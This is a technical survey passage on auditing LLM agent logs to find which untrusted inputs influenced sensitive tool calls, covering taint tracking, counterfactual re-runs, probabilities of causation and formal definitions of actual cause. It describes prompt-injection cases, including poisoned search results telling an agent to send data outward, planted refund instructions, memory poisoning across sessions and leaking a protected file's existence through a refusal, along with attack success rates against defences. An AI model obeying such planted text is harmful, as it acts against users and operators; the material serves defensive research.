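After an incident, an auditor often has the log of an ordinary agent, without labels or a plan. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to trace influence from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls in such logs. They distinguish three classes of flow. Explicit content propagation is value reuse, including rewording. Implicit control influence is control-flow dependence without any reused content. Asynchronous provenance reuse covers influence that crosses from one session or agent to another, usually through memory, as in RELAY. The procedure has four steps:

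1. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls and memory operations. It keeps source labels beside items saved to memory, so that the labels return when an agent retrieves those items.
2. At each sensitive call, it searches the arguments for content from each source. It looks for a marker string planted in the source, then for shared sequences of characters, and then for similarity of meaning, both with the whole source and with parts of it.
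3. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search returned no relevant information. It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call.
4. If the answer is no, it reports control influence.

The analysis takes place after the run, but the planted markers and the labels in memory must be in place before it. In step 3, a judge model predicts the agent's behaviour, and the confidence score is the judge's own estimate, so the result is weaker evidence than running the agent again. Because of the order of the steps, an input that both supplied a value and steered the choice is reported only for the value, since the search for control influence never starts.

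To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow by design. In the other half, a source and a sensitive call may both appear, but the one does not influence the other. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of flows found. The counts by class are more informative:

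| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: content reaches the call | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Flow: control influence only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, but source and call share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of pure control influence, which is a good result for a method that works from logs. NeuroTaint's designers built the benchmark themselves, though two of them reviewed all the scenario templates before comparing the systems. In their published example of this class, a poisoned search result contains an explicit instruction for the agent to send its results to an outside address. The passing remark about timing in SWITCH would probably be harder to detect.

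The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence about labels. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to enforce rules during a run, not to detect flows afterwards, and Cai and colleagues' version treats a known path from a source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of a flow. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, well above the score for FIDES. Of the 92 flows FIDES missed, 40 come from four frameworks on which it reported nothing. This looks more like a problem with how FIDES was connected to those frameworks than a weakness of the labelling rule, which would mark every call with everything in the context.

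The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to contain, which may differ from what happened in a run. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute this partly to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the sensitive call, leaving no flow to find.

The row on shared topics is the most worrying for auditors. NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 of these scenarios. A payment agent reads mostly about invoices and suppliers, so its logs would contain many sources that resemble its calls but did not influence them.

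### Influence through refused actions

The steering input in REFUSAL is the refusal of the over-limit payment, after which the agent charges the company card. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) examines how an attacker could exploit refusals. In the main example, planted text makes an agent try to read a protected password file, and the software denies permission. A missing file would have produced a "file not found" error, so the agent infers that the file exists and emails this to an outsider. Nothing from the file entered the context, so a system that tracks only returned data finds no connection between the email and the blocked call.

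Chinaei's system, ARM, records the refused call as a separate event, with its arguments and the reason for the refusal. It then draws what Chinaei calls a counterfactual edge from that event to the next tool call, and blocks any call that such an edge leads to, directly or through other calls. In REFUSAL, the edge would correctly link the refused payment to the card charge. A log that recorded only successful calls would connect the charge to the invoice but omit why the agent used the card.

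Despite the edge's name, ARM adds it based only on the order of calls, whether or not the agent would have made the next call anyway. If the agent checked the card's balance between the refusal and the charge, the edge would go to the balance check, and the charge would be linked to the refusal only if it used the check's result. Chinaei acknowledges both false alarms and missed chains of this kind. As written, the algorithm also records each call it blocks as a new refusal, so a single refusal could block everything that follows. The evaluation uses three hand-built scenarios and reports no false-alarm rate. An auditor should treat these edges as candidates for testing.

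The log has to identify the particular refusal that led the agent to get around the limit. A label that only distinguishes trusted from untrusted data would not help here, because the refusal comes from the company's own permission system, which is as trusted as anything in the context. FIDES and SPA avoid the situation by stopping when a call fails their checks.

### The other three cases

- COPY. Under the whole-context rule, the file of supplier details appears in the label for the choice of tool as well as in the label for the account number. If the agent passes the number as a hidden variable, or follows a SPA plan without a condition on the file, the file's label attaches to the argument alone. The auditor can then report value reuse without control-flow dependence.
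- DUPLICATE. The whole-context rule includes both files. If each file has its own label, Siddiqui and colleagues' search should return two minimal labels, each with one of the files, because either is enough to predict the payment. If both files are simply labelled untrusted, the search removes them together, the payment becomes much less likely, and the label stays. In a SPA plan that takes the number from one file after checking that the other agrees, one file supplies the value and both steer the payment.
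- RELAY. Girrens and Wang use a very similar case as their opening example: an agent saves a false account number from an invoice on Monday and uses it on Tuesday. SPA stores the label with the saved result and restores it on retrieval, so the trail leads back to the source. The whole-context rule can also cross from one run to the next if the memory system keeps labels, but the note then carries the label of everything the first agent had read before saving it, and the second agent's payment inherits them all.

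## Dependence as what would have happened otherwise

A call depends counterfactually on an input if the agent would not have made the call without that input. Siddiqui and colleagues' label search and the third step of NeuroTaint both rely on this idea. The definition covers both copied content and steering, and an auditor who can rerun the model can investigate such dependence by experiment.

David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object followed by another, where "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973) built a theory on this remark in *Causation*. Its core definition, as Baltimore (2011) states it, is that an event *e* causally depends on a distinct event *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. For an agent, *c* is the presence of an input in the context and *e* is the action.

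Lewis used possible worlds to explain when such a statement is true. Roughly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes it, the statement is true if *e* is missing from the worlds without *c* that are most similar to the actual one. An auditor can build something like such a world by editing the context and rerunning the model, but must first decide which edited run would be most similar to the real one. That means choosing what to replace the input with, which actions to treat as the same, and whether to rerun the later steps.

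### Comparing two probabilities

Lewis's definition gives a yes or a no, but because the model samples its actions, the auditor has to compare probabilities. Let $A$ be the set of tool calls that count as the action in question, and let $c_t[x \to x']$ be the recorded context with a replacement $x'$ in place of the input $x$. Then

$$p_1 = \pi(A \mid c_t), \qquad p_0 = \pi(A \mid c_t[x \to x']),$$

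and the action counterfactually depends on $x$, relative to $x'$ and $A$, when $p_1$ and $p_0$ differ. Since almost any edit shifts the probabilities slightly, the size of the difference matters more than its existence.

Suppose an auditor investigating SWITCH has only the log and a working copy of the model. In re-runs, the agent chooses the instant wire 90% of the time with the web page and 30% of the time without it, so the difference is 0.6 and the ratio is 3. For rare actions, the difference can be small even when the ratio is large. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is a difference of only 0.019, but it makes the action twenty times as likely.

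The auditor has to run the model repeatedly with the page as well as without it, because the recorded run is only one sample of the model's behavior. If the wire appears in 9 of 10 re-runs with the page and 3 of 10 without it, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.60 to 0.98 and 0.11 to 0.60, which just touch. With 100 re-runs of each kind at the same rates, the intervals narrow to 0.83 to 0.94 and 0.22 to 0.40.

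*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that re-runs agents from a chosen step and reports intervals of this kind. Repeated runs are needed even when the model's temperature is set to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token. Shah points out that the output of hosted models still varies because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. Having another language model read the log and give an opinion would take less computation, but on a benchmark that Shah cites, the best such judge found the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time.

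### What replaces the input

If the auditor deletes the input, the re-runs show what the agent would have done without reading it. If the auditor replaces the input instead, neutral text shows what the agent would have done after reading something uninformative, and a corrected version shows what it would have done if the input had been accurate.

Suppose the account number in COPY is out of date. If the auditor deletes the file, the agent has no number and cannot pay, so the payment depends on the file. But deleting a correct file would also stop the payment, because every payment needs an account number. If the auditor corrects the number instead, the agent pays the right account. This result is more useful to an investigator because it ties the mistake to the error in the file. If the auditor rewords the file but keeps the old number, the payment stays the same and the auditor finds no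 dependence.

In SWITCH, deleting the whole page may remove too much. If the page also gives the bank's cut-off time for standard transfers, deleting it could change the payment method for a reason unrelated to the warning. Deleting only the line about timing isolates the warning's effect. An auditor could also keep the line but rewrite it as a report, such as "the text states that funds must arrive today". The agent might well still choose the wire, because the deadline remains. Its choice would then depend on the deadline but not on how the page worded it.

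Any replacement can also have side effects. Deleting a tool's result leaves an unanswered call in the history, which the model would seldom see in practice and might respond to by repeating the call. A placeholder gives the agent new information. For example, NeuroTaint's message that a search found nothing relevant could make an agent more cautious. A verdict is therefore more trustworthy if it holds for several replacements than if it rests on only one.

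### What counts as the same action

The auditor also has to choose the set $A$. In SWITCH, the agent pays the invoice with or without the page, so there is no dependence if $A$ contains every call that pays it. If $A$ contains only instant wires, the difference is 0.6. In COPY, when the file is corrected, the agent still pays the same supplier but at a different account, so the correction matters only if $A$ is defined by the account. The auditor should choose $A$ to fit the complaint under investigation. If the company lost money to a wrong account, $A$ should be the payments to that account, whatever else differs between the calls.

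Requiring an identical string is simple but often misleading. Suppose the payment tool has a free-text reference field, which the agent words in ten equally likely ways. The probability of any one exact call is then 0.09 with the page and 0.03 without it. The difference falls from 0.6 to 0.06, although the page has the same influence as before. The ratio is still 3, provided the wording doesn't depend on the page.

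Identical strings can also stand for different actions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text game in which the agent picks a numbered option. Option 2 is to hide when the agent meets a bear, but to face the animal when it meets a lion. If the agent picked option 2 both times, an auditor who compared only the strings would conclude that it behaved the same way. Pona and colleagues instead classify each action by its meaning in context, such as cautious or courageous, and compare the classes. Experts or another language model can supply the classes, but classes that are too broad hide differences that matter.

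### Holding later steps fixed or running them again

An input may enter the context many steps before the action. In teacher-forced replay, the auditor edits only the input, leaves every other recorded step in place, and samples the final action again. Alternatively, the auditor can edit the input, restart the agent from that point, and let it choose every later step again.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose that in COPY the agent opens the file, writes the account number in its reasoning, and pays two steps later. If the auditor deletes the file's text but keeps the reasoning, the number is still in the context and the agent pays as before. In SWITCH, a sentence of reasoning such as "this needs an instant wire" would preserve the page's influence in the same way. If the auditor instead restarts the agent and withholds the input, the agent never writes that reasoning.

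*Tokengeist* (2026) deals with this by tracing influence backwards through the conversation, from an output to the earlier model output it relied on, then to the inputs behind that earlier output. When an ablation method was used to score influence, this tracing raised the score for recovering the links in a conversation by 28.4 points. Following the model's own earlier turns accounted for 11.1 of those points, and following the fixed links between tool calls and their results accounted for the rest.

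After a restart, the agent may recover what the auditor removed. If the file in COPY is still on the disk, the agent can open it again and make the same payment. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for shortening agents' contexts, treats a passage as of little importance when deciding what to drop if the agent can get its content back with one extra call. An auditor who wants to know what would have happened without the file has to remove it from the environment too, which requires a way to restore the recorded state.

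Re-running also introduces new randomness at every step. *CausalFlow* replaces a step in a failed run, reruns the later steps, and checks whether the run now succeeds. Shah warns that even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter in such tests, because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the decisive step later on. Shah proposes picking the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund, issues it, and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the decision often prevents the refund, while the confirmation comes too late to affect it. The rule therefore identifies the decision, but the auditor still has to find which inputs at that step produced it.

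### Raising a probability and causing an action

An input can raise the probability of an action without having caused it on a particular occasion. In SWITCH, the page raises the probability of a wire from 0.3 to 0.9, but the recorded run may be one in which the agent would have sent a wire anyway. Philosophers distinguish claims about types of cause from singular claims that one event caused another. Most audits, like most counterfactual analyses (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), concern singular claims.

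*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) studies the probability of necessity, $PN$. Here, $PN$ is the probability that the action would not have happened without the input, given that the input was present and the action did happen. Re-runs put bounds on $PN$ but do not determine it exactly, because no one can observe the same run both with and without the input.

Imagine 100 runs with the page, 90 of which end in a wire. Without the page, 30 of the 100 would have ended in a wire. At most, all 30 are among the 90, leaving 60 wires that needed the page. At the other extreme, 10 of the 30 are the runs that had no wire with the page, so only 20 are among the 90, leaving 70 wires that needed it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 60/90 and 70/90. Tian and Pearl's general formula is

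$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1},$$

which here gives

$$0.67 \le PN \le 0.78.$$

The page was probably necessary for the wire, but there is at least a 22% chance that it was not. The result rests on these assumptions:

1. There is no confounding, meaning that nothing else affecting the action varies with the presence of the input. An auditor who adds and removes the page in otherwise identical contexts satisfies this condition.
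2. The recorded run came from the same model, settings and context as the re-runs.
3. Each run has a definite answer to what would have happened without the page, because the outcome is fixed once the random numbers are. Tian and Pearl warn that this fails for quantum systems. It is a reasonable assumption for a model whose sampler uses a pseudorandom number generator.
4. The two probabilities are known exactly. With 100 re-runs of each kind they are not, and the most extreme values within the confidence intervals above widen the range to about 0.52 to 0.95.

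If the page can never prevent a wire that the agent would otherwise have sent, all 30 runs fall among the 90, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.67. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. It is plausible for a warning about urgency, but an auditor cannot verify it by counting outcomes. Some models might treat the urgency as suspicious and become less willing to send a wire.

The probability of necessity can be high even when an input has little effect on average. If an action has a probability of 2% with an input and 0.1% without it, the probability that the input was necessary when both occurred is at least 0.95. If the probabilities are 99% and 90%, it is at most about 0.10, although the input raises the action's probability by 9 percentage points instead of 1.9.

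According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required that an exposure at least double the risk of harm before holding someone responsible. Without confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the ratio is lower. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.9 with the exposure and 0.5 without it, the ratio is only 1.8, and the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56.

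Confounding can make the answer badly wrong. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, 16 in 1,000 people die when researchers assign them a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of only 0.125. Among people who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, these figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug. The trial alone was misleading because people who chose the drug differed from people in general.

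A similar problem arises when an agent decides whether to open a web page, because whatever led it to open the page may also affect how it pays. Comparing old logs with and without the page would mix the page's effect with the effect of whatever led the agent to open it. Editing the page while keeping the rest of the context fixed avoids this.

Later work extends the bounds. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for inputs and outcomes with more than two possible values, which would suit an agent that can send a wire, make a standard transfer or do nothing. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds when part of the causal structure is known.

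### Sharing randomness between the two runs

To replace the bounds with a single number, an auditor needs to know how the sampler would have used the same random numbers if the page had been missing. Suppose the payment method depends on one token with two options, and the sampler draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. Suppose also that it chooses the wire when $u < 0.9$ with the page, and when $u < 0.3$ without it. Every value of $u$ that gives a wire without the page also gives one with it, so the probability of necessity is $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$.

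Now suppose that the sampler lists the more probable option first. With the page, the wire comes first and again takes the values below 0.9. Without the page, the standard transfer comes first and takes the values below 0.7, so the wire takes the values from 0.7 up. The two wire ranges overlap only between 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability of necessity is $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. No number of ordinary re-runs could distinguish these samplers:

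| How the sampler makes its choice | Wire with page | Wire without page | Probability that the page was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in a fixed order | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated random numbers in the two runs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| More probable option first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

Gumbel-max is the sampler that Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use to define what a model would otherwise have written. It draws a noise value $u_v$ for every possible token $v$, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

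$$\log p_v + u_v.$$

This reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities. To generate the alternative text, the software changes the earlier text, which changes the $p_v$, but keeps each $u_v$. A token that the model originally chose is then replaced only if some other token's probability has risen relative to its own. With two options, this condition is equivalent to monotonicity, which gives the 0.67 in the table.

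In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra. Chatzi and colleagues then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The new story departed from the original within a few words when the model used fresh noise. It matched for longer with the original noise, but still ended differently because the new name had changed the model's probabilities.

The method needs the random number generator's state at every token. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because a run that restarts partway through would apply the random numbers to the wrong tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to store random numbers. It works backwards from the recorded text to random values that could have produced it, then uses them to generate alternatives. This requires access to the model's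 token probabilities.

It also assumes that Gumbel-max correctly describes the sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened in a given run. They justify choosing Gumbel-max mainly on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making. Pona and colleagues object that shared noise always favours the token the model originally produced, even when that token has come to mean something else, as option 2 does in their game. Their method shares noise between classes of action instead of tokens, and needs only samples from the model.

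Shared randomness can also give a better estimate of an average effect from few runs, a more modest use that doesn't depend on these arguments. *TRACER* (2026), which trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep, replays a run twice from the same saved point, once unchanged and once with one tool's output kept in full. Both replays use the same three random seeds, so less of the difference between them is due to chance. Shah notes that shared random numbers are hard to apply once the two contexts diverge. For most audits, the bounds are therefore the most that the evidence supports.

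### From ContextCite to live tests

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a widely used way of measuring how a model's output depends on parts of its context. Two later systems apply similar tests before an agent acts, as defences against prompt injection: CausalArmor, by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), and AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026). The three differ in the choices described above:

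| | ContextCite | CausalArmor | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the context | Deletes random sets of passages | Deletes one input at a time | Rewrites tool results to weaken commands |
| Same action | Identical text | Identical text | Same tool, with matching or acceptable arguments |
| Later steps | None; it tests one response | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model tested | The one that wrote the response | A smaller substitute | The agent's own |
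| Result | A score for each passage | User's request ranked against each input | Call allowed or blocked |

ContextCite splits the context into passages, usually sentences. It deletes a random selection, computes the probability $p$ of the original response given the remaining passages, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits a linear formula to predict the response's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, based on which passages are present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, and each remaining weight is a passage's score. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

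This works if only a few passages matter and their effects roughly add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true. They call the result contributive attribution because it measures a passage's influence on the response, not its support for it. A sentence that the model misread would still score highly. ContextCite never generates an alternative response, so it can show that a payment call has become less likely but not what the agent would have done instead.

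Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation required, which in *Tokengeist*'s experiments was 64 passes through the model for each attribution. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the effect of deleting each passage separately, partly by using smaller models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a method to predict the effects of deletions from the model's attention.

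CausalArmor runs its test when an agent proposes a consequential action $Y$, such as sending money. For the user's request and for each untrusted tool result $X$, it computes

$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X),$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the context without $X$, and divides by the length of $Y$. In its default setting, it suspects any tool result with a higher score than the user's request. A language model then removes instructions from the suspect text, and the agent chooses again. The software also blanks out the agent's reasoning from after the suspect text, since the reasoning could carry the instruction forward. Without this step, average attack success was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

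CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7% when the attacker adapted its text to the conversation. With CausalArmor, the agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 1.38 times as long.

CausalArmor is a poor detector of influence in general because it compares an input's effect with that of the user's request. In SWITCH, the page triples the chance of a wire, so removing it lowers the wire's log-probability by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Removing the user's request would probably lower it much further, so CausalArmor would raise no alarm.

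COPY might give the opposite result. If a ten-digit account number appears only in an untrusted file, a model without the file can do little better than guess, and the log-probability falls by up to $\ln 10^{10} \approx 23$. The file could then outrank the user's request even though nobody attacked the agent. This may be rarer than the arithmetic suggests, because the number may also appear in the agent's reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' aggregate results for ordinary tasks, the user's request ranked higher.

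Kim and colleagues use a substitute model because most commercial providers do not supply the necessary probabilities. Substitutes with more than about 12 billion parameters worked well as a defence, but an auditor who used one would be measuring the dependence of a model that did not take the action. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting one input at a time can miss influence that an attacker has spread over several, and that their test is not a full causal model.

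AttriGuard also starts from a difference in log-probability, between the real context and one in which tool results supply facts but do not steer the agent. Since neither that ideal context nor the probabilities are available, it uses an approximation:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, which the software holds back.
2. A language model rewrites the earlier tool results. It turns code-like structures into prose, and turns instructions into third-person descriptions, so that a command to send a document becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing requires another.
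3. The agent's model chooses again, with the rewritten results but the original record of its own actions. He and colleagues fix those actions because two free runs can drift apart for harmless reasons.
4. The software looks for the proposed call among the new ones. If the tool matches but the arguments do not, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task. If no call uses the same tool, or the judge objects, the software blocks the call.

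On AgentDojo, none of four standard attacks succeeded against agents with AttriGuard. The defence roughly doubled the number of tokens Llama 3.3 70B used. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded with the lightest rewriting. Requiring identical arguments in step 4 stopped every attack in that test but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%. He and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% against Llama.

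For an auditor, AttriGuard's main weakness is its reliance on a single re-run. An action with a probability of 0.3 without an input's influence will still reappear by chance 30% of the time, and an action with a probability of 0.7 whatever the input says will fail to reappear 30% of the time. To reduce this variation, He and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they can, but they still attribute a drop of roughly 20% in Llama's performance on travel tasks to unstable behaviour over long runs. In SWITCH, the rewriting would preserve the deadline, so the wire would probably reappear in the re-run and the page would pass as a source of facts. Both systems exist to stop unauthorised actions, but the size of an influence's effect does not show whether the influence was authorised.

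*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (2026) describes CausalTrace, a system that tests for dependence without re-running the agent. It builds a causal model from the recorded run and calculates whether the harm would have occurred if the planted instruction had been blocked. This takes less compute than re-running the agent, but the result depends on links that the software inferred from the log. Zhao's comparison with scrambled links is a reason to check such links before relying on them.

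### The other three cases

- DUPLICATE. Deleting either file changes nothing, so the test wrongly clears both. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down, and cases with a backup cause are the standard reason.
- RELAY. The second agent's payment depends on the memory note, as deleting or correcting the note would reveal. To test the document, the auditor has to correct it in the first run, let the first agent write a new note, and give that note to the second agent.
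- REFUSAL. If the auditor replaces the refusal with a message that the payment succeeded, the agent has no reason to charge the card, so the charge depends on the refusal. Replacing it with a message that the payment service is temporarily down tests something narrower. If the agent still charges the card, it would have responded to any failed payment in this way. If it waits and tries again, the charge was a response to the limit in particular.

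## When several inputs or steps cause an action together

In DUPLICATE, deleting either file and re-running the agent doesn't prevent the payment, because the agent can take the false account number from the other file. Deleting one input at a time therefore wrongly suggests that neither file influenced the payment, even though the agent would never have paid that account if both files had been missing.

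The same test can also overstate an input's influence. Suppose the company tells the agent to look up every account number in two files and to pay only if the files agree, and somebody falsifies both. Deleting either file stops the payment, so each looks wholly responsible. If the payment was otherwise certain, each deletion lowers its probability from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to 2, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

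Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ stand for the presence of the false number in each file, and $P$ for the payment to the false account. With $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", the two versions are

$$\text{DUPLICATE: } P = F_1 \lor F_2, \qquad \text{cross-check version: } P = F_1 \land F_2.$$

Actions commonly have joint causes. In REFUSAL, the agent would not have charged the card without the refusal, and could not have done so without the details on the invoice. Duplicate copies of the same information are probably more common in agents than the example suggests, because an agent that repeats an account number in its reasoning or saves it to memory adds another copy to its own context.

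### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers distinguish two ways a second cause can make the simple test fail. In overdetermination, several causes operate and each would have been enough alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and stops a backup from doing so. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example of preemption, taken from the philosophers Paul and Hall. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but most people still say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

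DUPLICATE becomes a case of preemption if file 2 is only a backup. Suppose the agent opens file 1, finds the number and pays, but would have opened file 2 if the number had been missing. The auditor can see from the log that the agent never read file 2, and can therefore tell which file caused the payment.

When both files are in the context, as in DUPLICATE, the log does not show whether one file preempted the other, as Suzy's throw preempts Billy's, or whether the two overdetermined the action. Unless someone can examine the model's internal computations, the auditor has no grounds for singling out one file as the cause, so it is safer to assume overdetermination.

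### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Wright developed a test for such cases in the 1980s, building on work by Hart and Honoré. It is known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held, the set was sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, gives a formal version. A fact $c$ directly causes $e$ if there is a set $W$ of other actual facts such that

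- $c$ and $W$ together are sufficient for $e$, and
- $W$ alone is not.

Causes can also form chains, so $c$ causes $e$ if it directly causes something that directly causes $e$, and so on.

To test file 1 in DUPLICATE, let $W$ contain the user's request and the tool's description but not file 2. Adding file 1 makes the set sufficient for the payment to the false account. The set is not sufficient before that because nothing in it contains the account number. File 1 is therefore a cause, and the same argument applies to file 2. This test succeeds where deletion fails because it can leave the other file out of the set without supposing that the file was absent.

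Critics object that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses Wright's example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, while the drinking alone does not, so the test seems to count the poisoning as a cause. Wright answered that the poison causes the death only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. The paper argues that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way. It also argues that the list of conditions has no obvious end, since Pamela must also have no immunity and receive no antidote.

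According to Beckers, Wright's later defence distinguishes logical sufficiency from sufficiency under a causal law, which links particular conditions to their immediate result. Beckers makes this precise with structural equations, which specify how each variable gets its value from others. The equation for a death by poison would then require the person to be alive when the poison acts. This answers the objection if everyone accepts the equations, but it shifts the dispute to how the equations were obtained.

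For an agent, the auditor would have to estimate the equations by re-running the model, and the results would be probabilities. Suppose the agent pays the false account 95% of the time with both files, 80% with either one and 0% with neither. If the threshold for sufficiency is 75%, each file is sufficient alone. If the threshold is 90%, only the two together are sufficient, and each is a necessary element of the pair. Both files are causes under NESS at either threshold, but at 90% the case looks like the cross-check version.

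Beckers raises a separate problem with chains. If file 1 had been missing in the backup version, the agent would have opened file 2, which would have led to the payment. By the chain rule, the absence of file 1 would then have caused the payment, just as its presence does in the actual run. To prevent this, Beckers requires that at least one alternative to the supposed cause would not produce the result by the same route or part of it. Under this condition, the presence of file 1 still counts as a cause in the actual run, but its absence would not count as one in the other run.

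### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed the most influential formal definition of an actual cause, meaning something that caused a particular event on a particular occasion. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions use structural equations and have three clauses. For an input and an action, the clauses of the 2005 version amount to this:

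1. AC1 (both happened): the input was present and the agent took the action.
2. AC2 (dependence under a contingency): the auditor can set some other variables to chosen values, called a contingency, so that (a) changing the input would prevent the action, and (b) leaving the input as it was would still produce it. Part (b) must hold even if the auditor applies only some of the contingency, or returns variables on the route from input to action to their actual values.
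3. AC3 (nothing superfluous): no smaller part of the proposed cause satisfies the first two clauses. Without AC3, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the match did.

To test file 1 in DUPLICATE, the auditor uses the absence of file 2 as the contingency. Deleting file 1 as well prevents the payment, which satisfies part (a). Restoring file 1 brings the payment back, which satisfies part (b). File 1 is therefore a cause, and so is file 2 by the same test.

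Part (b) excludes candidates like Billy's throw. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw passes part (a). But his rock did not actually hit the bottle. When that fact is restored, with Suzy still not throwing, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails part (b).

Halpern's 2015 version replaces AC2 with a simpler rule. The contingency may only freeze other variables at the values they actually had. In symbols, $X = x$ satisfies the new clause for an outcome $\varphi$ if there are an alternative value $x'$ and a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

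$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\; \neg\varphi,$$

meaning that $\varphi$ fails when somebody sets $X$ to $x'$ and holds $W$ at $w$.

Under the 2015 definition, the auditor may no longer suppose file 2 absent when testing file 1 in DUPLICATE, because file 2 was actually present. Neither file is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". In the cross-check version, each file is a cause by itself. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two structures, while under the earlier definitions each file is a cause in both.

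An auditor can also freeze steps in practice, using teacher-forced replay, which keeps the later recorded steps. In the backup version, if the auditor deletes file 1 and restarts the agent, it opens file 2 and still pays, so the restart shows no dependence on file 1. If the auditor deletes file 1 but keeps file 2 unread, as in the original run, the agent has no number to pay. File 1 is therefore a cause, and file 2 is not part of one. Holding steps fixed is thus better than restarting for finding a preempting cause.

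Halpern proves that if changing one variable alone would have prevented an outcome, that variable is a cause under all three versions. The repairs therefore change the result only when the simple test finds no dependence.

### Counterexamples and replies

Counterexamples prompted both revisions. In one by Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B shot and C did not. The 2005 definition no longer counts the loading as a cause.

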